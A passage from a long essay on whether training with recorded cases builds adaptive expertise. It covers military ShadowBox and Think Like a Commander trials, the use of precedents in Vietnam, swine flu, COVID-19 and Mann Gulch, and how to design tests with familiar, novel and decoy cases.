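The first trial took place at two Marine bases and lasted about three hours. Klein and Borders report 59 participants, although their two groups add up to 60. After each decision, 29 Marines saw the experts' choices and reasons and wrote down what they had missed. The other 31 ranked the options and explained their reasons, but never saw the experts' answers. Neither group held discussions. Half of the group with expert answers took the scenarios in reverse order, so an easy final scenario cannot explain that group's improvement.

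Marines who saw the experts' answers matched the panel's first choice 46 percent of the time on the first scenario and 59 percent on the last. The comparison group matched it 44 percent of the time on the last scenario (p = .02 for the difference). Klein and Borders describe a 28 percent improvement, which fits the first group's rise relative to its own starting score. The gap between the groups was 15 percentage points. Each scenario had only three or four decisions, so the first group's rise means that the average Marine matched the experts on about half a decision more in the last scenario than in the first. Twenty of the 29 Marines in that group improved and eight got worse, while in the comparison group 14 improved and 17 got worse.

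This is the strongest of the three trials because both groups did equal work and started at about the same level, but its design has a flaw. Klein and Borders write that they assigned Marines at random, yet everyone who saw the experts' answers was at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, while about half of the comparison group was at Camp Pendleton in California. They checked for a difference between the bases and found none.

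In the second trial, 30 new Army officers at Fort Benning, Georgia, did the same four scenarios on tablets, taking 47 minutes on average. Their agreement with the panel rose from 48 percent on the first scenario to 58 percent on the last, a relative improvement of 21 percent (p = .04). Everyone took the scenarios in the same order and there was no comparison group, so this trial mainly shows that the scenarios can be run on a tablet without a person to hand out booklets.

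Klein and Borders both worked for companies that helped develop ShadowBox training, and no independent team took part in the trials. *Training Military Personnel to Be "Good Strangers"*, the ShadowBox company's own summary, counts 89 people as trained, including the Marines who never saw the experts' answers.

### What a rising score means

In all three trials, the final test was the last scenario in the training series, on the same day and with the same expert panel. A rising score therefore shows that trainees came to agree with these experts about one kind of problem, but not that they could adapt to a different kind.

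The Marines may have needed even less than that to score better, because the panel valued trust in every scenario and a Marine who noticed this could have just picked the friendliest option. The panel was also less independent than it sounds. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and dropped five whose answers did not fit the aim of gaining trust. They had a reason, since the five had long combat experience but had seldom worked cooperatively with civilians. Still, the remaining three were bound to support what the course set out to teach.

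The format leaves out much of what makes a crisis novel. The trainee chooses from options that somebody else has already thought of. If a trainer had written a list for the crew of Flight 232 before anyone knew of such a failure, it might well not have included steering by throttle. The story also continues the same way whatever the trainee picks, so the trainee doesn't have to deal with the results of a mistake.

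Klein and Borders concede most of this. They do not know whether closer agreement leads to better performance on the job, and they accept that ready-made options are strong prompts. They reply that the trainees were not simply guessing what the panel wanted. At each decision, Klein and Borders asked trainees what they would do themselves and, separately, what they thought the experts would do, and used only the first answer. Many trainees knowingly disagreed with the panel. Asking both questions was a sensible precaution, but someone who has just read three sets of expert opinions may still lean towards them when answering for themselves.

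Klein and Borders argue more broadly that the training changed how people saw an encounter. Many trainees had been thinking only about security, and after reading the experts' reasons they began to think about trust as well. Klein and Borders believe that this outlook affects what people notice, expect and try, so it should help in encounters that no scenario describes. However, the same outlook worked in all four scenarios, just as every story in the experiments with the tumour puzzle led to the right scheme. To test the argument, a trainer would need an encounter that looks similar but in which trying to win trust is a mistake.

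In training for child protection workers, questions about what to do next revealed little because everyone followed the guidelines. Experts stood out much more clearly when the workers ranked goals or chose which signs to watch, which suggests asking those questions instead. A list of actions can test whether somebody knows the procedure, but the procedure does not fit a novel crisis.

### Scoring what officers notice

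In the US Army's Think Like a Commander programme, a captain watches a two- to four-minute video about a military problem, then types a list of everything a commander should consider before deciding, with no options to choose from. An instructor leads a discussion, and each captain compares their list with about 16 points that a panel of experts considered important.

The Army's researchers took the idea from chess. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its chess schools published their training manuals, and the researchers saw that Soviet trainers had done more than teach the principles of good play. They had drilled students in the habits of thought behind the principles until these became automatic. The Army programme tries to do the same with eight habits:

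- keeping the mission and the superior's purpose in mind
- treating the enemy as someone who thinks
- considering the terrain
- using everything available
- judging how long things take
- seeing the larger situation
- picturing how the battle will change
- planning for the unexpected

The programme's reasoning is that an officer who makes these checks without effort has more attention left for whatever is new, though automatic habits sound more like routine expertise than adaptive competence. Commoncog contends that such drills, which psychologists call deliberate practice, do not build adaptive expertise and may even harm it, but it leaves the argument for a future essay.

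Shadrick and Lussier (2004), in *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program*, followed 24 captains through seven of these exercises. On the first, the captains had 15 minutes and identified an average of 6.2 of the 16 points. On the seventh, they had three minutes and identified 10.3. The captains marked their own lists, but an expert checked them and confirmed between 82 and 93 percent of the points they had claimed.

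The captains found more in a fifth of the time, which is impressive, and here they had to produce the answers themselves. But there was no comparison group. Everybody also did the exercises in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier, though experts rated them as about equally hard. The scoring relies on a fixed list, so a captain who spotted a real danger that the panel had overlooked would get no credit. Shadrick and Lussier, who helped develop the programme, did not test whether the skill carried over to more realistic exercises. They also doubted that seven short sessions could make any habit automatic.

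### Studying cases and living through them

Researchers can compare studying cases with experience by testing officers who have been to war. Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz (2007), in *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*, gave three of the exercises, without any training, to 143 officers ranging from lieutenants to lieutenant colonels. About half had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. The two people marking the lists did not know which officers had served there.

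Veterans of the two wars identified 40 percent of the experts' points on average, and the other officers 33 percent. The advantage was clear among captains and majors but absent among lieutenants. Shadrick and colleagues suggest that lieutenants may not have known enough tactics to use what they saw, or that one weak group pulled down the average. If the first explanation is right, people learn more from field experience when they already know a good deal.

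Shadrick and colleagues compared these scores with those of the captains in the earlier training, none of whom had been to either war. By the end of the course, the captains found 65 percent of the points, while lieutenant colonels with some twenty years of service found about 39 percent. Shadrick (2006) reports in *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Thinking in United States Army Captains* that the difference was statistically significant. Shadrick and colleagues conclude that war is a good place to practise but a poor place to learn, since nobody stops a battle to correct a mistake or let an officer try again.

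The comparison does not support such a strong conclusion. The trained captains worked on different exercises, had coaching after each one, and could look at the list of eight habits while they wrote. They were already finding 39 percent of the points on their first exercise, before any feedback on their answers, so they had caught up with the lieutenant colonels before most of the training. Easier exercises, extra time or the list of habits could each explain that. The test also measured the skill the captains had been practising, while the lieutenant colonels had never needed to type a list for a panel. Shadrick and colleagues themselves say that a trained captain cannot command like a lieutenant colonel.

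Laboratory experiments allow a fairer comparison. Gonzalez, in *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games*, holds that in fast-changing situations people decide by drawing on experience, not by weighing descriptions of their options. In her theory, memory stores each experience as a situation, a decision and how well it worked. In a new situation, the value of an option is

V = Σpᵢxᵢ

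where xᵢ is how well the option turned out on a remembered occasion and pᵢ is the weight that occasion gets. The weight is greater for occasions that are recent, frequent or similar to the present one. If nothing in memory is similar enough, people fall back on general rules of thumb.

Under the theory, a recorded case could serve as an experience if it supplies all three parts. Gonzalez tested something close to this with a computer game that simulates a water plant, in which players switch pumps on and off to deliver all the water on time. One group saw only its results, and another got a detailed breakdown of them. Two other groups alternated between playing and watching replays, one of its own performance and the other of a highly skilled player's. The next day everyone played without help. Only the group that had watched the skilled player did better than the group that had seen only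 its results.

A record of someone else's performance was therefore more useful than a record of one's own. Gonzalez's explanation is that replaying your own game strengthens your memory of the poor decisions you made. But everyone in the experiment also played the game, so the result supports adding other people's experience to practice, not replacing practice with it. The game was also the same on both days, so the experiment tested only very near transfer.

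In another of her experiments, 33 students played the water game over three days. Some played 12 fast games in the first two days, and others played four slow ones in the same total time. On the third day everyone played at the fast pace, and those who had trained slowly did better. In a further experiment, training under a lighter workload prepared people better for a heavy one. Both results are encouraging for people who study cases at their own pace before an emergency, and they go against the idea that training should always be as stressful as the real thing.

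Gonzalez and her colleagues had people search images of luggage for dangerous objects. Those who had trained on many kinds of object were better at finding unfamiliar ones than those who had trained on a narrow set. This task is much simpler than deciding what to do in an emergency, but it did test people on objects they had never seen.

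## Choosing a precedent while a crisis is under way

Unlike trainees, whose instructors choose cases for them, leaders in a real crisis have to choose their own, often in a hurry and among colleagues who have other cases in mind. The students who had read about the fortress mostly failed to think of it when it would have helped. Leaders more often think of a parallel at once and then cannot set it aside.

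### Three parallels for Vietnam

In the summer of 1965, President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send many more American ground troops to South Vietnam, whose government was losing to communist insurgents backed by the North. His advisers argued from at least three precedents. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war followed. In Korea in 1950, American-led forces saved the South from a communist invasion. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists besieged and captured a French garrison, and French rule in Indochina ended soon afterwards.

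Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use historical analogies to reach decisions, and not only, as sceptics suspect, to sell decisions they have already made. In his account, an analogy helps leaders define the situation, judge the stakes and find a remedy. It also helps them judge whether the remedy would work, whether it is right and what dangers it carries.

Seen as another Korea, Vietnam was a case of a northern state attacking a southern one. American troops could stop the attack, and the main danger was that China would join in, as it had when American forces advanced into North Korea. Khong thinks this comparison explains the form of Johnson's decision. In July 1965, Johnson raised the number of troops from 75,000 to 125,000, but he would not call up the reserves or attack the North so hard that China might intervene. If he had only wanted an excuse to fight, he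 could have cited Munich for any of the stronger options. Officials used the same parallels in private papers as in public speeches, but this is weaker evidence that the parallels shaped the decision, because officials had to persuade one another in private too.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred the French precedent. In a memorandum of October 1964 he explained how Vietnam differed from Korea. In Korea the Americans had a United Nations mandate and many allies, the southern government was stable, and the enemy had marched an army across the border. In South Vietnam governments kept falling, and the North was sending men in slowly to join a rebellion. Ball expected the Americans to end up as the French had, fighting beside a weak government against people who would not give up.

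Khong explains why the Korean parallel prevailed partly by psychology, since people reach for events that come easily to mind and look similar on the surface. Korea and Vietnam were both divided Asian countries with communists in the north. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been responsible for Far Eastern affairs when the Korean War began, so he had first-hand experience of it. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government and knew its war well, but most of his colleagues saw Dien Bien Phu as another country's defeat. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether the French parallel was useful. He disliked that parallel and looked for differences, stressing that France had been fighting to keep a colony, with a divided public at home.

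The French parallel is easier to call apt now that the outcome is known. A reader's review of *Analogies at War*, for example, says that Ball was on the right track because he predicted a disaster. Dien Bien Phu was a good guide to the politics of the war but a poor guide to its battles. When North Vietnamese forces surrounded the American base at Khe Sanh in 1968, Johnson feared a repeat of the French defeat, but the defenders had far more air power than the French had, and they held out. A leader therefore has to ask which part of a crisis a precedent is supposed to help with.

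### A procedure, applied to swine flu

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, taught officials at Harvard how to use history, and based the book *Thinking in Time* (1986) on their course. Their procedure slows the step from "this looks like Korea" to "so we should send troops". According to The Good Men Project, an online magazine, people first separate what they know, what they don't know and what they are assuming. They list the similarities and differences between the present and each parallel, review the history of the issue, consider the options, and then test their assumptions again.

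One of the book's cases is the American swine flu programme of 1976, which Neustadt had already studied with Harvey Fineberg, a specialist in health policy. Because the case helped to shape the procedure, applying the procedure to it shows how the steps work but cannot show that they improve decisions.

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) recounts that in February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four of them, including one who had died, had a flu virus normally confined to pigs. Experts blamed a virus of this kind for the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people. On March 10, David Sencer, the CDC's director, met his vaccine advisers to decide what to do. They could have sorted the evidence as follows.

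| | The position on March 10, 1976 |
|---|---|
| Known | Thirteen soldiers had been ill with the virus and one had died. Blood samples suggested that as many as 500 had caught it, so it could pass between people. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies. Investigators had found no spread elsewhere in New Jersey, at other camps or abroad. |
| Unclear | Would the virus return in the next flu season? How severe would it be? Were recruits crowded into barracks in midwinter a special case? |
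| Presumed | A flu virus with new surface proteins always causes a pandemic. Pandemics come about once a decade. One dose each would be enough. Health workers could vaccinate the whole country in three months. Manufacturers would not need a new law to protect them from lawsuits. |

The sorting matters because Sencer listed a presumption as a fact. After the meeting he wrote a memorandum that went to President Gerald Ford, extracts of which appear in the chapter *Sencer Decides*. Under "Facts", he wrote that severe epidemics recur about every ten years. This was a presumption, because the experts had only three well-recorded pandemics to go on, those of 1918, 1957 and 1968. One adviser had summed up the meeting by saying that a pandemic had always followed a new strain, and concluded that "If we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice." That reasoning is sound only if the presumption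 is true.

The likenesses and differences come next, for more than one precedent.

| Precedent | Likenesses to 1976 | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| The 1918 pandemic | A related virus, young adults at risk, and early cases in an army camp | Antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that had killed many patients. There was time to make a vaccine. By the 1920s the virus had become mild. |
| The 1957 and 1968 pandemics | New surface proteins and little immunity | Those viruses were already spreading through Asia before they reached the United States. |
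| Two human infections with swine viruses, in 1974 and 1975 | A pig virus in people | Both patients had been close to pigs, and the virus went no further than their families. The soldiers had no contact with pigs. |

The third row comes from *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). Millar also worked on the programme. Other infections like those at Fort Dix may have gone unreported. Like the harmless halts before the carrier attack in Gaza, they would have left little trace, so it was natural to compare Fort Dix only with outbreaks that became disasters.

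The decision was hurried because vaccine had reached Americans too late in 1957 and 1968, and because manufacturers faced a deadline in March 1976. They had just finished the next season's vaccine, which they grew in fertilised eggs, and if they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for months. That deadline applied only to making a swine flu vaccine, not to injecting people, but Sencer presented both as a single choice of "go or no go".

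The obvious alternative was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Sencer's staff rejected this because immunity takes two weeks to develop, while air travellers could carry the virus across the country in days. Some sceptics said later that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak. Neither side could prove its case in March, but the people at the meeting would at least have debated the question if they had decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it.

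The last step is to test the presumptions. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody said a number aloud. Neustadt and May suggest a way to get one, in a passage from Gina Kolata's book *Flu* reproduced on the blog Thingfinder (2024). An official asks an expert whether it would be right to tell the press that the odds are X and, if the expert says no, tries Y. Once two experts give different odds, the official can ask each why.

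Their other test is named after Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the meeting, who asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but got no answer. In its general form, *Alexander's question* is what new evidence would change our minds, and what we would do then.

Ford announced the programme, and health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people. Officials stopped the vaccinations in December, after Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, appeared to be unusually common among those vaccinated. No pandemic came, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

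Accounts differ on how much the memory of 1918 was to blame. Sencer and Millar maintain that the CDC played it down and compared the threat with 1957 and 1968, and that someone on the health secretary's staff brought up 1918 with the White House. Christopher Klein, writing on History.com, also reports that administration officials invoked 1918 more than the scientists did. But Sencer's own memorandum invited the comparison, because the second of its "Facts" linked the virus to the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 450,000 Americans.

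Sencer and Millar also argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact. Even a 2 percent chance of a severe pandemic was a good reason to make a vaccine. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the 1978 study, Neustadt and Fineberg accept that some response was certain. They think closer questioning would have changed its size and timing, for example by making mass vaccination wait for a second outbreak of an agreed size, though they admit that this is partly hindsight.

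### COVID-19 and the memory of SARS

Baroness Hallett, who chairs Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). The inquiry's first report, *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024), criticised officials for planning only for influenza, although a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable" (The National, 2024). The National put British deaths at about 230,000.

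Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick. This view is defensible for influenza, because one person usually infects the next within about three days, which leaves little time to find and quarantine contacts. With the original strain of COVID-19 the interval was nearer five days, so quick tracing could do much more. Officials who treated the new virus as a kind of flu therefore underestimated how much they could do to contain it.

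Several Asian governments had more relevant experience. SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, killed people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore in 2003, and Taiwan set up a national command centre the next year. In 2015 one traveller brought a third coronavirus disease, MERS, to South Korea, where 38 people died. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency and contact tracers could see phone and bank card records. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed seven people in Taiwan, fewer than 1,000 in South Korea and more than 70,000 in Britain.

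The gap is enormous, and it is tempting to credit first-hand experience with all of it. However, these countries differed in much else:

- Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control who arrived. Britain is an island too, but a great many infected travellers came back from Italy, Spain and France before anybody was looking for them.
- South Korea had companies able to make tests in large numbers within weeks.
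- Many people in East Asia already wore masks when they were ill.
- Britain had more old people than either country as a share of its population, and far more obesity.
- South Koreans accepted a degree of surveillance that British governments might not have dared to propose.

Other countries also weaken the pattern. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and a plan built on influenza, yet it eliminated the virus for much of 2020. Canada lost 44 people to SARS, more than any other country outside Asia. In 2020 it did better than Britain but far worse than South Korea. Most of its SARS deaths were in Ontario, which had a higher COVID-19 death rate in 2020 than British Columbia. Bonnie Henry, who led British Columbia's response, had worked on the SARS outbreak in Toronto, so she may have brought some of that experience with her. With so few countries and so many differences between them,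 nobody can say how much of the gap in outcomes is due to experience.

It is also unclear whether Taiwan's experience of SARS was first-hand in the sense that matters to a learner. Seventeen years separated SARS from COVID-19, and many of the people who staffed Taiwan's response in 2020 had not fought SARS. They inherited laws, laboratories and routines. In NATO's terms these were "lessons learned", because the organisation had changed, whereas Britain had only a "lesson identified". British officials held an exercise in 2016 about an imported outbreak of MERS, and the resulting report recommended studying South Korea's response. British planners therefore had a record of secondhand experience with a coronavirus, but made little use of it.

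Living through an epidemic may persuade governments to pay for changes that a report only recommends. If so, first-hand experience gives institutions a stronger motive to act, but this is weaker evidence about whether an individual can learn from a record. The inquiry's remedy, a new strategy and a nationwide exercise at least every three years, is meant to supply some of that motive without an epidemic.

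SARS was also an imperfect precedent. Its patients were most infectious when they were clearly ill, so isolating the sick was enough to stop it. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they had symptoms, so a government that copied its SARS response exactly would have failed. Hong Kong kept deaths very low for two years by keeping the virus out, and as a result many old people saw no urgent need for a vaccine. When a faster-spreading variant arrived in early 2022, too few of the oldest residents were vaccinated, and about 9,000 people died within months.

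### Learning during the event

When no earlier case fits, people may still learn from the crisis itself. Donald Moynihan, who studies public administration, calls this *intracrisis learning*. He examined the task force that fought an outbreak of Newcastle disease, a deadly poultry infection, in California in 2002 and 2003. He found, as quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that its members quickly learned from field experience, wrote down what worked as operating procedures and shared them. A skilled permanent staff retained this knowledge, which the Dutch intelligence unit in Mali could not do with its six-month tours. Moynihan also credits planning and working relationships from before the outbreak.

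This is one successful case, and the work suited learning because teams did similar jobs at one property after another and could correct a mistake at the next. Hospitals treating COVID-19 had the same advantage. Britain had a poor precedent for controlling the disease, but its doctors began a large trial of possible treatments in March 2020, and by mid-June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

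On August 5, 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote forest, landed at Mann Gulch in Montana to fight a fire and joined a ranger who was already there. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick reanalyses what happened to them, relying on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. He points out that the men expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning, like most of their earlier fires.

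Signs that the precedent was wrong accumulated, but the men discounted them. Although the flames looked fierce, one of the crew was taking photographs and the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat with the ranger, so the men concluded that the danger could not be great. Then Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead of them. He turned the crew round, led them up a steep, grassy slope with flames thirty feet high gaining on them, and told them to drop their tools. He then lit a fire in the grass in front of them and shouted at them to lie down with him in the ashes, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn.

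Nobody joined Dodge. One man, probably the second in command, seems to have said, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here." Dodge survived in the ashes, two others escaped through a crevice in the ridge, and thirteen men died.

Weick argues that the men stopped understanding their situation at the same time as their organisation broke down. They had spread out along the hillside, they hardly knew their foreman, and an order to drop their tools left them unsure of their role. An order to lie down in a fire then seemed mad. The evidence for what they felt is thin. Maclean interviewed the two surviving crew members almost thirty years later, when Dodge was long dead, and a Forest Service official had persuaded witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. The men may simply have been unable to hear Dodge over the flames, or have judged that they could reach the ridge, which two of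 them did reach.

James Fenimore Cooper had already described an escape fire in his 1827 novel *The Prairie*, but there is no evidence that Dodge had read it, and most of his experience was in forests, where the method does not work. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* suggests that he put the idea together from what he knew about how fires burn and from the Forest Service's four rules for emergencies, one of which was to choose where the fire hits you. This resembles the process in Spiro's theory, in which people assemble a response from pieces, though nobody knows what Dodge was thinking.

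Reading might have mattered more for the crew than for Dodge. They only had to recognise an escape fire, not invent one, and a man who had read Cooper could have understood Dodge's order at once. Firefighters later learned the tactic in training. Studying solutions from other people's emergencies may help people follow a colleague who proposes something strange, even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

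### When to drop a precedent

These cases suggest some signs that a precedent has stopped being useful. The signs are inferred from a few famous failures, and nobody has tested them as a set.

- People keep finding separate excuses for things that do not fit. At Mann Gulch each sign had an innocent explanation, but the men needed a new one every few minutes.
- Something that should have happened by now has not. When Americans began to receive swine flu shots in October 1976, eight months had passed without another outbreak.
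- The old remedy depended on a condition that is missing. Isolating the sick worked against SARS because few people spread it before they felt ill.
- Nobody can answer Alexander's question. If no evidence would change the plan, people are no longer using the precedent to predict anything.
- Only opponents have looked for differences. Bundy examined the French parallel closely, and Ball had to do the same for the Korean one.

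The signs are easier to notice if people write down early what they expect to happen and by when. Fire crews do something similar when they agree on a trigger point, such as a ridge, and plan to leave before the fire crosses it. Trigger points can still fail. In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) studied a 2013 fire in Arizona that killed 19 firefighters. They describe "trigger traps", in which the fire kept changing and the crew kept reacting, without a chance to work out what was going on.

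Dropping a precedent too readily is also dangerous, because most emergencies resemble earlier ones and a crew with no idea of what is happening may run. People can give up the precedent as a whole and keep the parts that still apply. If Weick's reconstruction is right, Dodge stopped believing he could control the fire by morning, but still relied on the fact that grass cannot burn twice.

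## Testing whether people have adapted or only remembered

Dodge probably devised his escape fire by combining things he already knew, although it looks like an invention. An examiner must decide whether a new combination of old knowledge counts as adapting before judging whether he adapted or only remembered.

### Whether recombination is adaptation

One reason to count a new combination of remembered parts as adaptation is that people have nothing else to work with. The crew of Flight 232 already knew that extra thrust on one side turns an airplane. An examiner who gave no credit for remembered parts would have to fail them, along with everyone else who ever handled an emergency well. Listeners accept that a person can say something new using only familiar words. If Spiro is right that experts meet a new case by assembling pieces of earlier ones, any novelty must be in how they combine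 those pieces.

One objection to counting any new combination of remembered parts as adaptation is that it makes adaptation too easy to find. In hindsight, an observer can trace almost any response to earlier experience, including a fatal one. The men who ran for the ridge at Mann Gulch were presumably also combining things they knew about fires and slopes. A trainee can combine parts of two procedures without understanding either, and be right by luck. In Hatano and Inagaki's account, adaptive competence depends on knowing why a procedure works.

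Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) take a stricter view in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They write that nobody can train for the unknown, and that if somebody did, the response would not be "resilient" and would only mean "falling back upon extant training". Taken literally, this makes it impossible to train anyone for the unexpected, since whatever a course taught would no longer count as resilience. But a course can teach the parts of a response without teaching the whole. Pilots can learn how uneven thrust affects an airplane without being taught what to do when an engine and the rudder fail together. If they then cope with both failures, they are using their training and also doing something it did not contain.

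So recombination is probably necessary for adapting but does not prove it. The important question is whether people choose the pieces to suit the present situation or simply repeat what they remember. An examiner cannot see this directly, but it affects what people do when the situation changes. That suggests a workable criterion with three conditions, illustrated here by soldiers who have studied the carrier attack in Gaza:

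- The learner responds to what has changed. If snipers cover the street, the soldier notices them and takes them into account.
- The learner gives up the stored answer when it no longer fits. The soldier keeps the squad inside the carrier, although the lesson was to get out early.
- The learner can say what would change the plan. The soldier would order everyone out if attackers began to get close.

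A single good decision could be a lucky guess, so the examiner needs many cases. Some must be cases where the old answer is still right, because a learner who distrusts every stored answer will reject the good ones along with the bad. Asking people what would change their plan, a version of Alexander's question, favours those who talk well. The neonatal nurses acted on signs that they could not at first describe, so an examiner should judge a decision regardless of how well the person explains it.

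### Designing the test

Whether a case is novel depends on what the learner has already seen, so the trainer lists every case in the course, noting how it looks, why the remedy works and what the right response is. The trainer then writes test cases that change particular details. Three kinds of test case are needed, illustrated below with invented examples.

| Kind of case | Example for soldiers who studied the carrier attack | Right response | How to score well without adapting |
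|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A carrier waits behind a bulldozer on another city street, where attackers can get close unseen. | Get out and take cover. | Repeat the lesson. |
| Novel | Soldiers wait in a boat beside a harbour wall while engineers clear the landing place. Attackers could reach the wall unseen. | Move away from the wall until the way is clear. | Guess, or know a similar case from elsewhere. |
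| Decoy | A carrier waits behind a bulldozer on a city street. Snipers cover the road, and friendly troops hold the buildings on both sides. | Stay inside. | Distrust anything that looks familiar. |

A *decoy case* looks like a known one but needs a different response. It is also novel in the strict sense, but the change is easier to miss than a change from a carrier to a boat. A soldier who understood that waiting gives attackers time to approach could work out all three answers.

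The trainer also needs a comparison group to tell how much the course added to what people could do anyway. The simplest is a set of similar people, chosen at random, who spend the same time on something else and take the same test.

People who know that an emergency is coming have less to work out when it happens. Inside Science, a science news service, reports that pilots in simulators can often guess what is about to happen from the pattern of the session. Examiners should therefore hide the timing of emergencies and include sessions where nothing goes wrong. They may also need to hide the purpose of the test, because people who know it is about adapting will look for the trick.

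A test on the last day of a course measures what people can do while the cases are fresh. The ability to apply what they learned to new situations weakens with time, so the examiner should test them again after weeks or months. The later test should use new cases, because people also learn from the first test.

Scoring responses by how closely they match those of experts would penalise a good response that the experts had not thought of. A simulator avoids this by showing whether the response works. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 20 working airline crews flew each of two simulated emergencies. Raters scored the crews from 1, meaning the crew had lost the aircraft, to 5. A score of 3 met the federal standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

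The examiner should record people's reasons as well as their choices, preferably during the test. Keren, Franke and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing Decision Making under Stress Using Virtual Reality Environments*, point out that people questioned afterwards misremember, and cannot report what they never stored in memory. They put 23 novice and 39 veteran firefighters in a ten-foot-wide room with screens on the walls, floor and ceiling. When the firefighters clicked a button, a table appeared in the air, with the options along the top and the considerations down the side. They looked at a cell and clicked to hear the information in it, while the computer logged what they consulted, in what order and for how long.

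The veterans could also make poor decisions. Firefighters often seemed to use Klein's recognition process when time was short, but less often when they had to weigh one good against another. In a test of adaptation, a log like this would show whether a trainee ever looked at what had changed, but the table prompts people, as ShadowBox's ready-made options do.

### Decoy cases in medicine

Medical researchers have run some of the most careful decoy experiments on people, and researchers now use the same idea on language models. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), 38 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what they thought was a separate study, they diagnosed eight written cases. Two cases resembled the disease they had read about and two resembled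 the other disease, but none of these four patients had either disease. The other four cases disguised the purpose of the study.

This design needs no untrained group. Each resident had read one of two entries, and the decoys for those who had read one were ordinary cases for those who had read the other, so the researchers could measure the effect of reading on the same cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, residents averaged 0.56 on the decoys and 0.70 on the cases resembling the disease they had not read about (p = .016). They were about twice as likely to name a disease if they had read its entry. Reading an accurate article for a few minutes made them worse at diagnosing patients who only appeared to have the disease it described.

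The researchers then asked the residents to diagnose the decoys again, this time reviewing the findings systematically, and the average rose to 0.71. That is encouraging, but a second attempt at the same cases may have helped by itself, and a commander at a fire may not get one.

Knowing more about the diseases may protect doctors from availability bias better than thinking for longer. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) had 62 residents first judge whether suggested diagnoses were plausible, and then diagnose eight new cases. Four of the eight resembled diseases the residents had just seen, but none had those diagnoses. Finally, the residents had up to two seconds to say whether each finding in a series belonged to a particular disease, including some findings that distinguish it from similar diseases.

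Overall, recent exposure made no significant difference. But residents who were worse at recognising the distinguishing findings fell for an average of 0.97 of the four decoys, compared with 0.35 among those who were better (p = .001). The two halves had similar years of practice and spent about the same time on the decoys. Both took roughly four seconds longer over decoys than over the other cases, perhaps because something bothered them, but the less knowledgeable half still made more errors. The researchers measured this knowledge rather than teaching it, so the better half may also have differed in other ways. The result still supports training people on pairs of cases that look alike but need different responses.

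Two other studies help with writing decoys. In *Why do doctors make mistakes?* (2014), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues found that conspicuous but misleading symptoms caused errors if they came early in a case, but not near the end, so a decoy should open with whatever makes it look familiar. In *Availability Bias Causes Misdiagnoses by Physicians*, Li, Cheng and Liu wrote eight cases for a trial with 46 residents: three that resembled dengue fever, a tropical infection, one that really was dengue, and four that were unrelated. The test needs the real dengue case because a doctor who has simply become suspicious of the obvious answer will get it wrong.

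### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 60 fire officers, 30 chosen at random attend a course on recorded cases while the other 30 do administrative work. A month later, all 60 take an unannounced test with equal numbers of familiar, novel and decoy cases. Scores are percentages of correct decisions.

| Kind of case | Trained | Untrained | Trained minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
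| Familiar | 85 | 60 | +25 |
| Novel | 62 | 55 | +7 |
| Decoy | 40 | 58 | −18 |

The examiner can calculate three quantities:

- gain on what the course taught: 85 − 60 = 25
- transfer to novel cases: 62 − 55 = 7
- cost on decoys: 58 − 40 = 18

An ordinary end-of-course exam contains only familiar cases, so it would show only the trained officers' score of 85. They scored 62 on novel cases, but untrained officers scored 55, so only 7 of the 25 points that training added on familiar cases, or 28 percent, carried over. On decoys, the trained officers did worse than the untrained ones. The untrained officers scored between 55 and 60 on all three kinds of case, so the kinds were about equally hard, and difficulty alone cannot explain the trained group's fall from 85 on familiar cases to 40 on decoys.

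This pattern suggests that many officers learned to match a new case to an old one by its appearance and repeat the old answer. Their recorded reasons would help the trainer decide what they should practice next. Officers who never mention the feature that changed need practice in noticing such changes, while those who mention it but still give the old answer need practice in abandoning a plan.

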